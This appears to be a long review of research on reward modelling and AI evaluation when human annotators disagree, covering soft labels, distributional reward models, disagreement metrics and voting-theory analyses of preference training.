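AI judges also tend to pick a side on questions that divide people. Zhang and colleagues studied an AI judge that scores responses for the WildBench benchmark. When people disagreed about whether a chatbot should answer a request or refuse it, the judge always gave the higher score to the response that complied. In six cases, the prompt was unclear and one chatbot asked the user what they meant. That chatbot lost in five of them. Ten votes from such a judge would make a contested pair look unanimous. The language models in the kidney experiments also tended not to leave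 a choice open.

AI is more useful for predicting where people will disagree. When Kohli trained a model on the full distribution of 100 human labels per item, its uncertainty about new items correlated with human disagreement at 0.64, compared with 0.49 when the same model was trained on majority labels. Such predictions could help choose pairs for stage 2. But this model had 100 labels per item to learn from, and its task was to judge the meaning of sentences, so it might not detect a conflict between honesty and kindness. AI models also disagree more with one another on texts that divide human coders, so their disagreement could serve as a cheap warning sign.

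Another option is to have AI help human annotators work faster. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, asked 18 people to mark events in surveillance videos and label them as normal or abnormal. When people were shown AI suggestions that they could edit or delete, they took 23% less time on average and agreed with one another more. Most of the extra agreement seems to have been about when events started and ended, since the variety of labels changed only slightly.

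The study was small, and the researchers don't rule out that the suggestions influenced what people thought they saw. That risk is probably greater with preferences. An annotator torn between the blunt and gentle replies has little reason to resist a suggested answer, and if all eighty torn annotators accepted the same suggestion, the developer would see a large majority that didn't exist before. It would be safer to let AI summarise long responses or check facts, and to hide its verdict until the annotator has voted.

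## Training and testing reward models on disagreement

When a pair of responses has several votes, the developer can train on a soft label, which keeps the share of votes for each answer. For the business-plan vote, the soft label is 0.6 for the blunt reply, whereas a majority label would be 1. Researchers often recommend soft labels to preserve disagreement, but the mild consensus, the split population and the torn annotators all produce the same 0.6. A reward model trained on soft labels can therefore learn how much people disagree about a pair, but not what kind of disagreement it is.

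Some other reward models output a separate prediction for each annotator or a range of scores for each response. These outputs can hold more information than a soft label, but only if the training labels contain it.

### From majority labels to soft labels

Majority labels don't even record how much annotators disagreed. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined a dataset in which three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or neither. Its results suggest that majority labels make a model overconfident on posts near the line between hateful and offensive. The authors think reward models may have the same problem, but they call this a hypothesis because they tested one boundary in one dataset. With only three annotators per post, they also couldn't tell a real difference of opinion from one person misreading the post.

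Soft labels pull the score gap back towards 0.41, which matches a 60–40 vote. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only through a smaller gap. The model would give the same gap to two replies that everyone finds nearly equal and to two replies over which people have strong but opposing preferences.

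Soft labels don't always make a reward model better at picking the preferred response. On the benchmark RewardBench, a model that Fang and colleagues trained on MultiPref votes was right 71.7% of the time with soft labels and 75.9% with majority labels. When the training data was HelpSteer3 instead, soft labels did better, at 79.4% against 77.7%. On a second benchmark, though, soft labels gave predicted probabilities with a lower average squared error for both datasets.

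Many datasets have only one vote per pair, so they provide no vote share to train on. To get one, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, collected ten votes per pair from the language model Llama 3 70B. If k of the ten votes go to A, the margin is |k − 5| / 5, which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0.2 for a 6–4 vote. Training then minimises −ln σ(d − margin), where d is the preferred response's lead in score. This loss encourages a wider lead when more of the ten votes agree.

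To test the method, three people estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. The standard model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 on prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 on prompts with several valid answers. Adding the margin raised the second correlation to 0.63 and left the first almost unchanged. The result is encouraging but indirect, because all the training votes came from one AI model and the test used people's guesses about how others would vote.

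### One output per annotator or group

If the dataset records which annotator gave each label, a model can learn to predict each person's vote separately. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes a network that shares most of its layers across annotators but has a separate output for each one. Counting the predicted votes gave a better prediction of the majority verdict than training directly on that verdict.

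Suppose a network of this kind had learned exactly how likely each of the hundred annotators is to choose the blunt reply:

| Population | Outputs | Average | Variance | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild consensus | 100 at 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Split population | 60 at 1 and 40 at 0 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| Internal conflict | 20 at 1 and 80 at 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

A person who chooses A with probability p has an average vote of 2p − 1, so persistent disagreement (τ) is four times the variance of the outputs. The soft label is only the average column. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), which trains AI judges to predict vote shares, defines its target as this average and treats a population with firm views as a special case.

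Real outputs are harder to interpret because an output of 0.5 may come from a torn annotator, one who wavers, or a network that has too little data on that person. Most annotators never judge a given pair, so the network has to infer their votes on it from their votes on other pairs. If annotators have cast few votes, the network's predictions for them will tend towards the average across all annotators, and two firmly opposed camps can look like a mild consensus.

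*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) uses an algorithm to group annotators who tend to agree, then trains one output per group, which gives each output more data than training one per annotator. On several subjective language tasks, this method performed better than training on majority labels or training one output per annotator. It also needed less computing than training a separate model for each annotator.

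Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's votes. Shirali and colleagues prove that if such a method reliably finds the best policy for the average person, it can learn only from pairs on which all types of people agree, even if every type judged every pair. Fitting individual reward models first avoids discarding the other pairs, but requires more training and storage.

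*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to represent disagreement without annotator codes. The method trains a small set of reward models and gives each a weight. The set is "pairwise calibrated" if, for every pair, the weighted share of models that rank A above B matches the share of people who prefer A. In the business-plan vote, 60% of people preferred the blunt reply. A single model that ranks it first implies a share of 100%, so its squared error is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. Ten equally weighted models, six of which rank the blunt reply first, reduce the error to zero.

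The number of models needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. Finding a perfectly calibrated set of models is computationally hard even for a single prompt, so Halpern and colleagues add one model at a time, training each on the remaining errors.

These models can't be assumed to represent real groups. The paper acknowledges that infinitely many populations fit the same vote shares, and its method looks for any set of models that matches them. Each model also ranks one reply firmly above the other, so even a mild consensus turns into six models for the blunt reply and four against it, which looks like two camps.

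### A mean and a spread

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed reward models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. In their mean-and-spread version, the scores follow a bell curve with mean r and standard deviation s. The model imagines that each judgment draws one score for A and one for B, and that the higher score wins. The probability of a vote for A is then

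P(A preferred to B) = Φ(z), where z = (r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)

and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The loss is −ln Φ(z) for each vote for A and −ln(1 − Φ(z)) for each vote for B. If a share p of the votes went to A, the average loss is

−p ln Φ(z) − (1 − p) ln(1 − Φ(z)).

As with the Bradley–Terry loss, the minimum lies where the predicted probability equals p. For p = 0.6, z must be about 0.25. Many combinations of means and spreads give this value:

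| | Small spread | Large spread |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score of A | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Mean score of B | −0.09 | −0.54 |
| Spread of each score | 0.5 | 3 |
| z | 0.18 / 0.71 = 0.25 | 1.08 / 4.24 = 0.25 |
| Probability of a vote for A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average loss | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In the first pair, the responses are nearly equal and people's scores vary little. In the second, A is clearly better on average, but scores vary widely. The loss is the same for both descriptions, so we can't use the votes to choose between them.

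The numbers in the second column are six times those in the first. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying every mean and every spread by the same positive number leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. Annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so the multiplier could even differ from prompt to prompt. In practice, a network tends to score similar prompts in similar ways, which limits this, but that tendency isn't evidence about how much people disagree.

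Their solution is to also ask whether each response clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. With the bars at −1 and 1, response A in the small-spread pair would clear the low bar 98.5% of the time and the high bar 3.4% of the time. In the large-spread pair, it would clear them 70% and 44% of the time. These two percentages are enough to solve for the two unknowns. If z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals the low-bar and high-bar percentages, the spread is 2 / (z₁ − z₂), which gives 0.5 for A in the small-spread pair and 3 for A in the large-spread pair.

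With these extra labels, RewardBench accuracy after training on MultiPref rose from 73.2% for the ordinary mean-and-spread model to between 78.4% and 82.1%. But the labels came from AI judges or another reward model, not from many people. The ordinary model was trained without them, so some of the improvement may come from the other AI systems' ability to judge quality. A spread learned this way may also reflect those systems' scores more than human disagreement.

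### Two kinds of judgment in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested their method on artificial data, where they knew which responses a hidden factor affected. They represented each response as a number *a* between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, a response's value to people was *a*. Above 0.8, it was 2*a* half the time and zero the other half, depending on a factor missing from the model's input. The model correctly predicted a wide spread of values for responses above 0.8.

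They then turned to HH-RLHF. For half of the comparisons in this dataset, annotators had chosen the more helpful and honest response, and for the other half, the less harmful one. The researchers mixed the two halves without telling the model which instruction applied to which comparison. They measured the effect with explained variance:

explained variance = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average squared spread).

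A value of 1 would mean that the responses themselves account for all the variation in scores. The results were:

| Training data | Mean-and-spread model | Model with fixed score levels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, unmarked | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The second model assigns a probability to each of several fixed score levels instead of using a bell curve. In both models, mixing the judgments lowered explained variance. In the mean-and-spread model, the average squared spread was 0.12 times the variance of the means for helpfulness alone and 0.89 times for the mixture. Cautious scoring, which ranks responses by a low point in the predicted range instead of the mean, then favoured harmful answers less often.

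This is good evidence that predicted spread can reveal that information is missing. The spread doesn't identify what is missing, which the researchers knew only because they had hidden it themselves. The same number can also mean different things in different models. A value of 0.53 could come from the mixed data in one model or from the harmlessness data alone in the other.

### Finding the divided pairs

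Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models distinguish response pairs that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on. They used MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets in which they had studied the causes of disagreement. Standard models favored one response about as strongly in divided pairs as in agreed ones, even when each vote was a separate training example. A Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref majority labels gave the response it scored higher an average 66% chance of winning on pairs that most annotators had called a tie.

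A model that captured disagreement would predict close votes on divided pairs. To measure this, the researchers calculated how often a model would rank a randomly chosen divided pair as more divided than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Picks the preferred response (MultiPref) | Detects division (MultiPref) | Picks the preferred response (HelpSteer2) | Detects division (HelpSteer2) |
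|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Earlier mean-and-spread loss | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| New mean-and-spread loss | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |

The standard models did no better than chance. The new mean-and-spread model did better while matching their accuracy, but its score of 0.62 is still weak, because it would put the wrong pair first almost four times in ten.

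The new loss uses whether annotators reported a tie, a slight preference or a significant one, which the earlier loss did not use. It treats a score difference of less than 0.5 as a tie, a difference between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. It also accounts for the possibility that a person who scores one response highly may score a similar one highly too.

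These cut-offs fix the scale of the scores, which plain votes don't determine. Leaving aside the allowance for similar responses, the small-spread pair above should produce about 51% ties and 4% significant preferences. The large-spread pair should produce 9% ties and 73% significant preferences, many of them in opposite directions. In both pairs, A has a 60% chance of winning a forced choice. Graded labels can therefore distinguish two pairs that forced choices can't, and they take annotators little extra effort.

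### AI judges on divided pairs

AI judges, which compare responses in many benchmarks, don't seem to detect when annotators are divided either. In MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested named a winner in 74% of the pairs that divided annotators and 73% of the pairs they agreed on. In HelpSteer2, the figures were 57% and 65%. The judge was able to call ties, since it named a winner in only 43% of the MultiPref pairs that most annotators considered tied.

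A judge may be right to pick the majority's favourite when people disagree about a pair, but the benchmark then records the same win as if everyone had agreed. The judge can also systematically favour certain kinds of response. With the WildBench judge, for example, complying responses beat refusals 68% of the time and lost 18% when people disagreed. On unclear prompts, responses that covered several readings scored 8.5 out of 10 on average, against 6.9 for those that asked for clarification.

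The researchers suggest using a distributional reward model to find divisive prompts and removing them from general benchmarks. In WildBench, they inspected the 50 prompts that their model rated most divisive. Twenty-one involved a choice between complying and refusing, and eight were unclear. Removing divisive prompts would make chatbot rankings fairer, but the benchmark would no longer test how chatbots behave when people disagree. It seems better to report results on those prompts separately.

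Studies comparing AI judges with people on contested items often favour the judge. They compare the judge with the median human rating but compare people with one another's individual ratings, which are more erratic than a median. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed human ratings of code summaries, code readability and commit messages (short notes explaining a change to a program). It used a fairer comparison, which leaves one person out and compares that person with the median of the others. By that standard, the best judges from the original studies scored below people on all three datasets overall.

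Selecting contested items also exaggerates how well the judge does compared with people. If researchers choose items because three people's ratings diverge, those three are bound to agree poorly, whereas the judge's rating plays no part in the choice. When He and colleagues put a left-out person in the judge's place, that person also appeared to outperform the others on the contested code summaries. Three more recent models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better than the original judges. These were technical judgments, so the figures may differ for questions like the business plan, but the same two biases would affect any comparison.

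### What does the predicted spread measure?

The mean-and-spread model draws new scores for every judgment without representing why the scores vary. If the training data are anonymous forced choices, the same means and spreads can fit all three populations.

A single bell curve also has the wrong shape when raters split into two camps. Suppose sixty people score a reply 2 and forty score it −3. A bell curve fitted to these scores has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 2.4, so it peaks at 0, a score nobody gave.

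Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, avoid this by not assuming any particular shape for the distribution of scores. Their model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a score remains, then repeats the process to produce a set of scores. In HelpSteer2, they found that 28% of responses had helpfulness ratings in clusters with a gap between them, and 24% had both low and high ratings. With only a handful of raters per response, some of these gaps must be due to chance.

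Their model predicted score distributions with several peaks more often when people disagreed more. It did so for 63% of responses with both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of responses whose ratings differed by at most one point. To match the human helpfulness ratings, its predicted scores would have to move by an average of 0.80 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.03 points for a baseline that predicts the same overall distribution for every response. For correctness ratings, the baseline did slightly better on two of three measures.

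Two peaks in the ratings don't prove that the annotators form two camps. A torn annotator might rate the blunt reply high when thinking about honesty and low when thinking about kindness. If all the annotators did this, the ratings would have two peaks even with no camps.

The spread probably also reflects gaps in what the model has learned, although Siththaranjan and colleagues intended it to capture hidden context, not a shortage of data. When Wang and colleagues discarded the 30% of decisions about which their model was least certain, its accuracy in choosing answers to mathematics problems rose from 50.8% to 57.0%. These problems have right answers, so that uncertainty is unlikely to reflect a conflict of values. A large spread on the business-plan replies could likewise mean that the model was trained on few business plans.

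Ghafouri and colleagues propose separating the sources by dividing the variance in annotations into "artifact" variance, estimated from people's inconsistent answers, and "preference" variance, which comes from people who are consistent but differ from each other. This would distinguish the split population from the mild consensus. Under internal conflict, however, the method would
count the random answers of torn annotators as an artifact, even though these annotators care about both honesty and kindness.

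Flanigan and Si point out that, in a search for consensus, indifference shows where people would be flexible and conflict shows where the moral difficulty lies. One spread can't represent both indifference and conflict.

A more direct solution is to train separate outputs on the labels that distinguish the cases. Saravanan and colleagues showed that a no-preference button reveals α and repeated questions reveal τ, so one output could predict how often people would press the button and another how often one person would give the same answer twice. For the business-plan pair, these two predictions together would distinguish the three populations.

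None of the reward models described here learned from planned repeats. It is unclear how well a network could predict these numbers for new pairs, because the calibration data would cover only a few hundred pairs.

### Scoring predictions of disagreement

Accuracy against the majority label is a poor test of these models, because a prediction of 51% counts the same as one of 99%. The 2025 Learning With Disagreements shared task, a competition for models that learn from divided labels, therefore used two other tests. Models had to predict the share of annotators who chose each label in one test, and the label each annotator chose in the other. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the results for four datasets on sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence implies another.

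For the vote shares, the organisers mainly used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the errors in the predicted shares. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) also uses the soft Brier score, which squares each error first and so punishes overconfident predictions more. If people divide 60–40, the scores are:

| Prediction | Manhattan distance | Soft Brier score |
|---|---|---|
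| 60–40 | 0 | 0 |
| 70–30 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 100–0 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

For rating scales, the organisers used the Wasserstein distance, which also takes into account how far apart the ratings are. If everyone gave a response 5 points, the distance is 1 for a prediction that everyone gave 4, and 4 for a prediction that everyone gave 1. The Manhattan distance would be 2 in both cases.

Earlier editions used cross-entropy, the same formula as the training loss for soft labels. Under that measure, a perfect prediction scores 0.67 on a 60–40 item but 0 on a unanimous one, so contested items always look like failures. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which subtracts the unavoidable part of the score. It also rejects expected calibration error, a common check of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy,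 because it considers only the most likely answer. If the majority label counts as correct, a model that predicts 60% on every 60–40 item is always right, so it looks underconfident even though its predictions are perfect.

The Manhattan distance has its own weakness: when there are few votes, it can favor a model that overstates agreement. Suppose the true division is 60–40 but only one person has judged each item. A model that always predicts 60–40 gets an average distance of 0.96, while one that always predicts 100–0 gets 0.80, and lower is better. The soft Brier score, where lower is also better, ranks them correctly, at 0.48 for the 60–40 prediction and 0.80 for the 100–0 prediction. Kohli describes this score as strictly proper, meaning a model gets its best expected score only by predicting the true probabilities. The problem with the Manhattan distance shrinks as votes accumulate,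 but many preference datasets have only one vote per pair.

A model can also do well because its training loss matches the test metric. One team in the competition trained directly on the Manhattan error and tied for first place in predicting vote shares for irony. Kohli guards against this by also using scores that none of the compared models had trained on.

In the 2025 competition, the three best teams all predicted individual annotators' labels first, then added up the predictions to get vote shares. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, 2025) came second by showing a language model ten earlier labels from each annotator. The winning team found that such examples helped a great deal, while facts such as age and gender made almost no difference.

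The gains were modest on the irony data, where 506 people each judged some of the texts. The best system's vote shares were off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for a baseline that made the same prediction every time. Each text had about five votes, so even a perfect prediction for a text with a true 60–40 split would be off by 17 points on average. For individual labels, the best system was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test whether any system could predict new people's labels.

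*Whose Gold?* (2026) adds that the choice of annotators may change the result, and measures AI judges against each population separately. A judge could look accurate against a vote share pooled across two populations but match neither population.

Predicting vote shares can't test whether a model recognises the kind of disagreement, because the right answer for the business plan is 60–40 in every case. Predicting individual votes tests part of it. A perfect model would make no errors in a split population, but it would be wrong 40% of the time in a mild consensus, because nobody's next vote is predictable. It would also be wrong 40% of the time under internal conflict, because it would get all twenty firm supporters of the blunt reply right and half of the eighty torn annotators wrong. A 40% error rate may therefore be poor on one pair and the best possible on another, and a developer needs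 repeated answers to know which.

A direct test of predicted spread would use pairs for which the developer has measured τ and α with repeats and extra buttons. The pairs should have similar vote shares, because otherwise a model could score well just by recognising close votes. If predicted spread rises with τ but not with α, it mainly reflects lasting differences between people. If it rises with both, the developer can't tell from a large spread on the business-plan pair whether to offer users a choice of tone or to write a reply that is both honest and kind.

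## Turning the labels into a decision

Even if a developer collects every label described so far for the business-plan pair, the labels don't determine which reply the system should give each person. Training on the pooled votes makes that decision by applying a particular voting rule, the Borda count.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

A response's Borda count is the average share of comparisons that it wins against other responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training ranks responses in exactly this order, provided that annotators compare randomly drawn pairs and the model is free to give each response any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of research that applies voting theory to AI training, give a short proof:

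1. Training is complete when changing any one score no longer lowers the loss. For each response, this happens when the win rate that the model predicts, averaged over all opponents, equals the actual average win rate, which is the Borda count.
2. Raising a response's score raises its predicted win rate against every opponent, so a higher score always goes with a higher predicted average.
3. A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

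Only the averages have to match, so the model can be wrong about a particular pair. To see how, add a third reply to the business-plan example. Response C leaves the plan aside and explains how to get free debt advice. Suppose the hundred annotators judge the replies as if the savings were their own, and that we could measure how much each reply would benefit them:

| Annotators | Blunt reply (A) | Gentle reply (B) | Debt advice (C) |
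|---|---|---|---|
| 60 who want the truth | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 30 who want encouragement | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 who are already deep in debt | 1 | 2 | 20 |

Everyone votes for whichever reply benefits them more. The blunt reply beats the gentle one by 60 to 40, as before, and beats the debt advice by the same margin. The gentle reply beats the debt advice by 90 to 10. Three reasonable rules then choose three different replies:

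| Rule | Blunt | Gentle | Debt advice | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 | Blunt |
| Borda count | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.25 | Gentle |
| Average benefit | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 | Debt advice |

A Bradley–Terry model trained on these votes scores the gentle reply about 0.15 higher than the blunt one. It predicts that the blunt reply would win only 46% of comparisons between the two, although 60 of the 100 annotators chose it. The gentle reply scores higher because it easily beat the debt advice.

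If the developer had replaced each split with the majority's choice before training, the blunt reply would have ranked first. According to the survey, training on majority labels ranks responses by how many other responses they beat by majority vote, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. Choosing between soft labels and majority labels can therefore change which reply the system learns to give.

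The Borda count also depends on which responses are in the dataset. In this example, the gentle reply comes first only if the debt advice makes up more than a quarter of the sampled responses. Language models often produce the same answer in several wordings, so a few extra paraphrases of the debt advice could change the winner from blunt to gentle even if everyone's preferences stay the same.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem of near-duplicates with a group choosing a restaurant. A Chinese restaurant beats an Indian one by 52% to 48%. Someone then lists the two floors of the Chinese restaurant as separate options, and its supporters split evenly between them, so the Indian restaurant gets the most first choices and wins. The Borda count has a similar weakness. One remedy in the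 paper gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but a developer still has to decide how to measure similarity.

Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to test how often the mix of options matters. They estimated how much different political groups valued each answer, then calculated the Borda counts that simulated comparisons would produce. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136. The test used survey answers rather than chatbot replies, but collecting more votes wouldn't remove the effect, because it isn't caused by too little data.

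The Borda count still has the advantage that it tends to favour responses most people find acceptable over ones that a narrow majority loves and everyone else dislikes. But it can reward blandness. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equal groups judging summaries. The first group values a long summary at 4 points, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values them at 0, 1 and 4. The third gives the medium summary 1 point and the others 0. The long and short summaries each average 1.33 points and the medium one only 1, but the medium one has the highest Borda count because it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others.

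### How much each person cares

The debt advice lost both votes because a vote can't show that ten people needed it badly. The college-aid example of Siththaranjan and colleagues, in which a chatbot learns whether to mention the Pell Grant, has the same structure. Suppose 60% of students slightly prefer an answer that doesn't mention the grant, which is worth 1 unit to each of them. The other 40% badly need to hear about it, which is worth 10 units to each. The vote is 0.6 against mentioning the grant, but the average benefit of mentioning it is

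0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 units per student.

Mentioning the grant would still be better on average with less extreme numbers, as long as it was worth more than 1.5 units to the students who need it. By this standard, a 60–40 vote picks the worse response whenever the minority has more than 1.5 times as much at stake per person as the majority. In a 90–10 vote, the minority would need to have more than nine times as much at stake.

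Siththaranjan and colleagues also explain how the Borda count loses this information. In effect, it replaces the benefit a person gets from a response with the rank that person gives it, then averages the ranks. In the three-reply example, the debt advice is worth 20 to the people in debt and the blunt reply is worth 3 to the people who want the truth, but each gets the same top rank from its group.

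The researchers acknowledge that counting intensity has its own danger, because it gives extra influence to the people with the most extreme preferences. These include people who need a grant, but may also include fanatics.

The developer also has no obvious way to compare one person's units with another's. The figure of 3.4 assumes that a unit means the same to a low-income student as to a wealthy one, and neither votes nor ratings can confirm that. A developer could put everyone on a scale from 0 for their least favourite response to 1 for their favourite, but with two responses this gives everyone the same stake, and the result is 0.6 against 0.4 again. Outcomes such as money are easier to compare. Thousands of dollars in aid clearly matter more than a few seconds spent reading an irrelevant sentence. The business plan is harder, because the developer would have to weigh lost savings against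 humiliation.

If the developer asks for ratings, people have a reason to exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. If the first person honestly reports 3, the average is 5, but reporting 0 lowers it to 4, closer to their own view. The median prevents this because it stays at 6 whether they report 3 or 0. However, the median would also reject mentioning the grant, because mentioning it is worth −1 to most students, which makes the median −1 however much the others need the grant.

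People can also vote dishonestly. In the three-reply example, suppose eleven of the sixty people who want the truth pretend to prefer the debt advice to the gentle reply. The gentle reply's Borda count falls to 0.595, and the blunt reply wins with 0.60. Conitzer and colleagues note that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards this kind of tactic. Paid annotators who will never use the system have little reason to vote this way. Users whose feedback trains a product they rely on have more reason to try the tactic, and an organised campaign could also use it.

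### What other rules need to know

Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, offers many alternatives, but none is perfect. Conitzer and colleagues begin with Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem about rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. Such a rule should put X above Y if everyone does, and its ranking of X and Y should depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always prevails, meets both conditions. Most other rules let a third option affect how two others rank, as the debt advice did.

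Sometimes even the majority's wishes are circular. Conitzer and colleagues give this example with 23 voters:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

X beats Y by 12 to 11, Y beats Z by 13 to 10, and Z beats X by 15 to 8. Z wins under the Borda count. X wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes. Y wins under ranked pairs, which in this case ignores the narrowest of the three majorities. The winner depends on the rule even though each voter ranked the options consistently.

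One way to choose between rules is to list properties, called axioms, that any acceptable rule should have. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, test reward training against two of them. Pareto optimality requires the rule to rank A above B if everyone prefers A to B. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's choices on all pairs form one consistent ranking, the rule returns that ranking. The Borda count violates pairwise majority consistency in the three-reply example, because it puts the gentle reply first when majorities rank the replies blunt, gentle, debt advice.

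A failure of Pareto optimality is more surprising. It can't happen if the model can give each response any score, but it can if the model calculates scores as a weighted sum of fixed features. Because the same weights then determine every score, training may misrank a pair that annotators ranked unanimously to fit other pairs that have more influence on the loss. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both axioms, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a training algorithm that violates them less often than the Bradley–Terry model does. Unanimity is probably rare among large groups of annotators, but *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) argues that Pareto optimality matters more when the "voters" are a few principles. If one reply is more helpful, more honest and more harmless than another, a reward model should not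 score it lower.

Another approach measures how much a rule can lose by relying on votes. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit the method delivers. A perfect method would have a distortion of 1. The paper assumes that benefits run from 0 to 1 and that each person votes by the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a number β describes how closely votes follow benefits. With β = 5, someone picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 about 99.3% of the time.

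If each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.5 for β = 5. The proof uses a small group with a lot at stake. Suppose one response is worth 1 to 1% of users and nothing to everyone else. Every other response is worth 0.004 to the remaining 99% and nothing to the 1%. The few users who need the special response nearly always vote for it, the rest lean very slightly against it, and every comparison comes out at about 50–50. No method can pick out the special response from these votes, although it is about 2.5 times as good on average as any other.

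The Borda count, and so standard reward training, has a higher distortion than this minimum, but never more than the square of the minimum, about 6.4 for β = 5. The result also applies to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two anonymous AI models and a Bradley–Terry model turns the comparisons into a ranking. The top model could be much less useful to the average user than one further down. These are worst cases, and typical losses may be far smaller.

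Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average. For the 23 voters, that mix is X 27% of the time, Y 64% and Z 9%. But if one response beats all the others, the method always chooses it. With only the blunt and gentle replies available, it would give everyone the blunt reply, including the forty people who prefer the gentle one.

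Rules that protect the worst-off need more information. In the survey's example, one response is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are the same, but many people would think the first response fairer. One rule that favors it multiplies people's benefits instead of adding them, since for two people 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. One comparison per person isn't enough to determine which response such a rule should choose. Two can be enough if benefits depend on the features of a response in a simple way.

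Shirali and colleagues defend the ordinary average on technical grounds. Adding ten points to all of one person's scores changes neither that person's votes nor the ranking by average benefit, but it can change who counts as worst off. They prove that only weighted averages of people's scores avoid this problem, and equal weights are the natural choice. The argument shows what comparisons can support, but not that the average is fair. They call the choice of rule a social and policy question and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

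The rules differ mainly in what a developer has to collect:

| Rule | Reply it chooses | Information needed beyond the 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority comparison | The one that beats each of the others | The majority's choice on every pair of replies |
| Borda count | The one with the highest average win rate | Win rates on every pair, and a decision about which replies to include |
| Nash learning | A mix that no other mix beats | Win rates on every pair |
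| Median rating | The one with the highest middle rating | Each person's rating of each reply |
| Average benefit | The one with the highest average benefit | How much each person gains or loses, on a common scale |
| Protecting the worst-off | The one that leaves the worst-off group in the best position | Each group's benefit, on a common scale with a common zero |

If the blunt and gentle replies are the only options, the 0.6 is enough to apply the first three rules, and all three result in the blunt reply.

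### Following a shared lean

The easiest case is a mild consensus, where each person would choose the blunt reply 60% of the time. The system should always give the blunt reply, which will match what the person would have picked on that occasion 60% of the time. If it instead copied the vote by giving the blunt reply to a random 60% of users and the gentle reply to the rest, it would match only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time.

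A weak lean shouldn't count for much against other considerations. If people waver because the two replies seem about equally good, the developer can reasonably choose the one that is shorter or cheaper to produce. If bluntness were likely to seriously harm one user in a hundred, that risk would outweigh a weak lean toward the blunt reply.

### Serving a split population

In the split population, giving everyone the blunt reply again satisfies 60% of people, but the same 40% lose every time. Choosing at random in proportion to the votes satisfies only 52% on average, although it gives each person in the minority their preferred reply 40% of the time. Personalising the reply can satisfy everyone.

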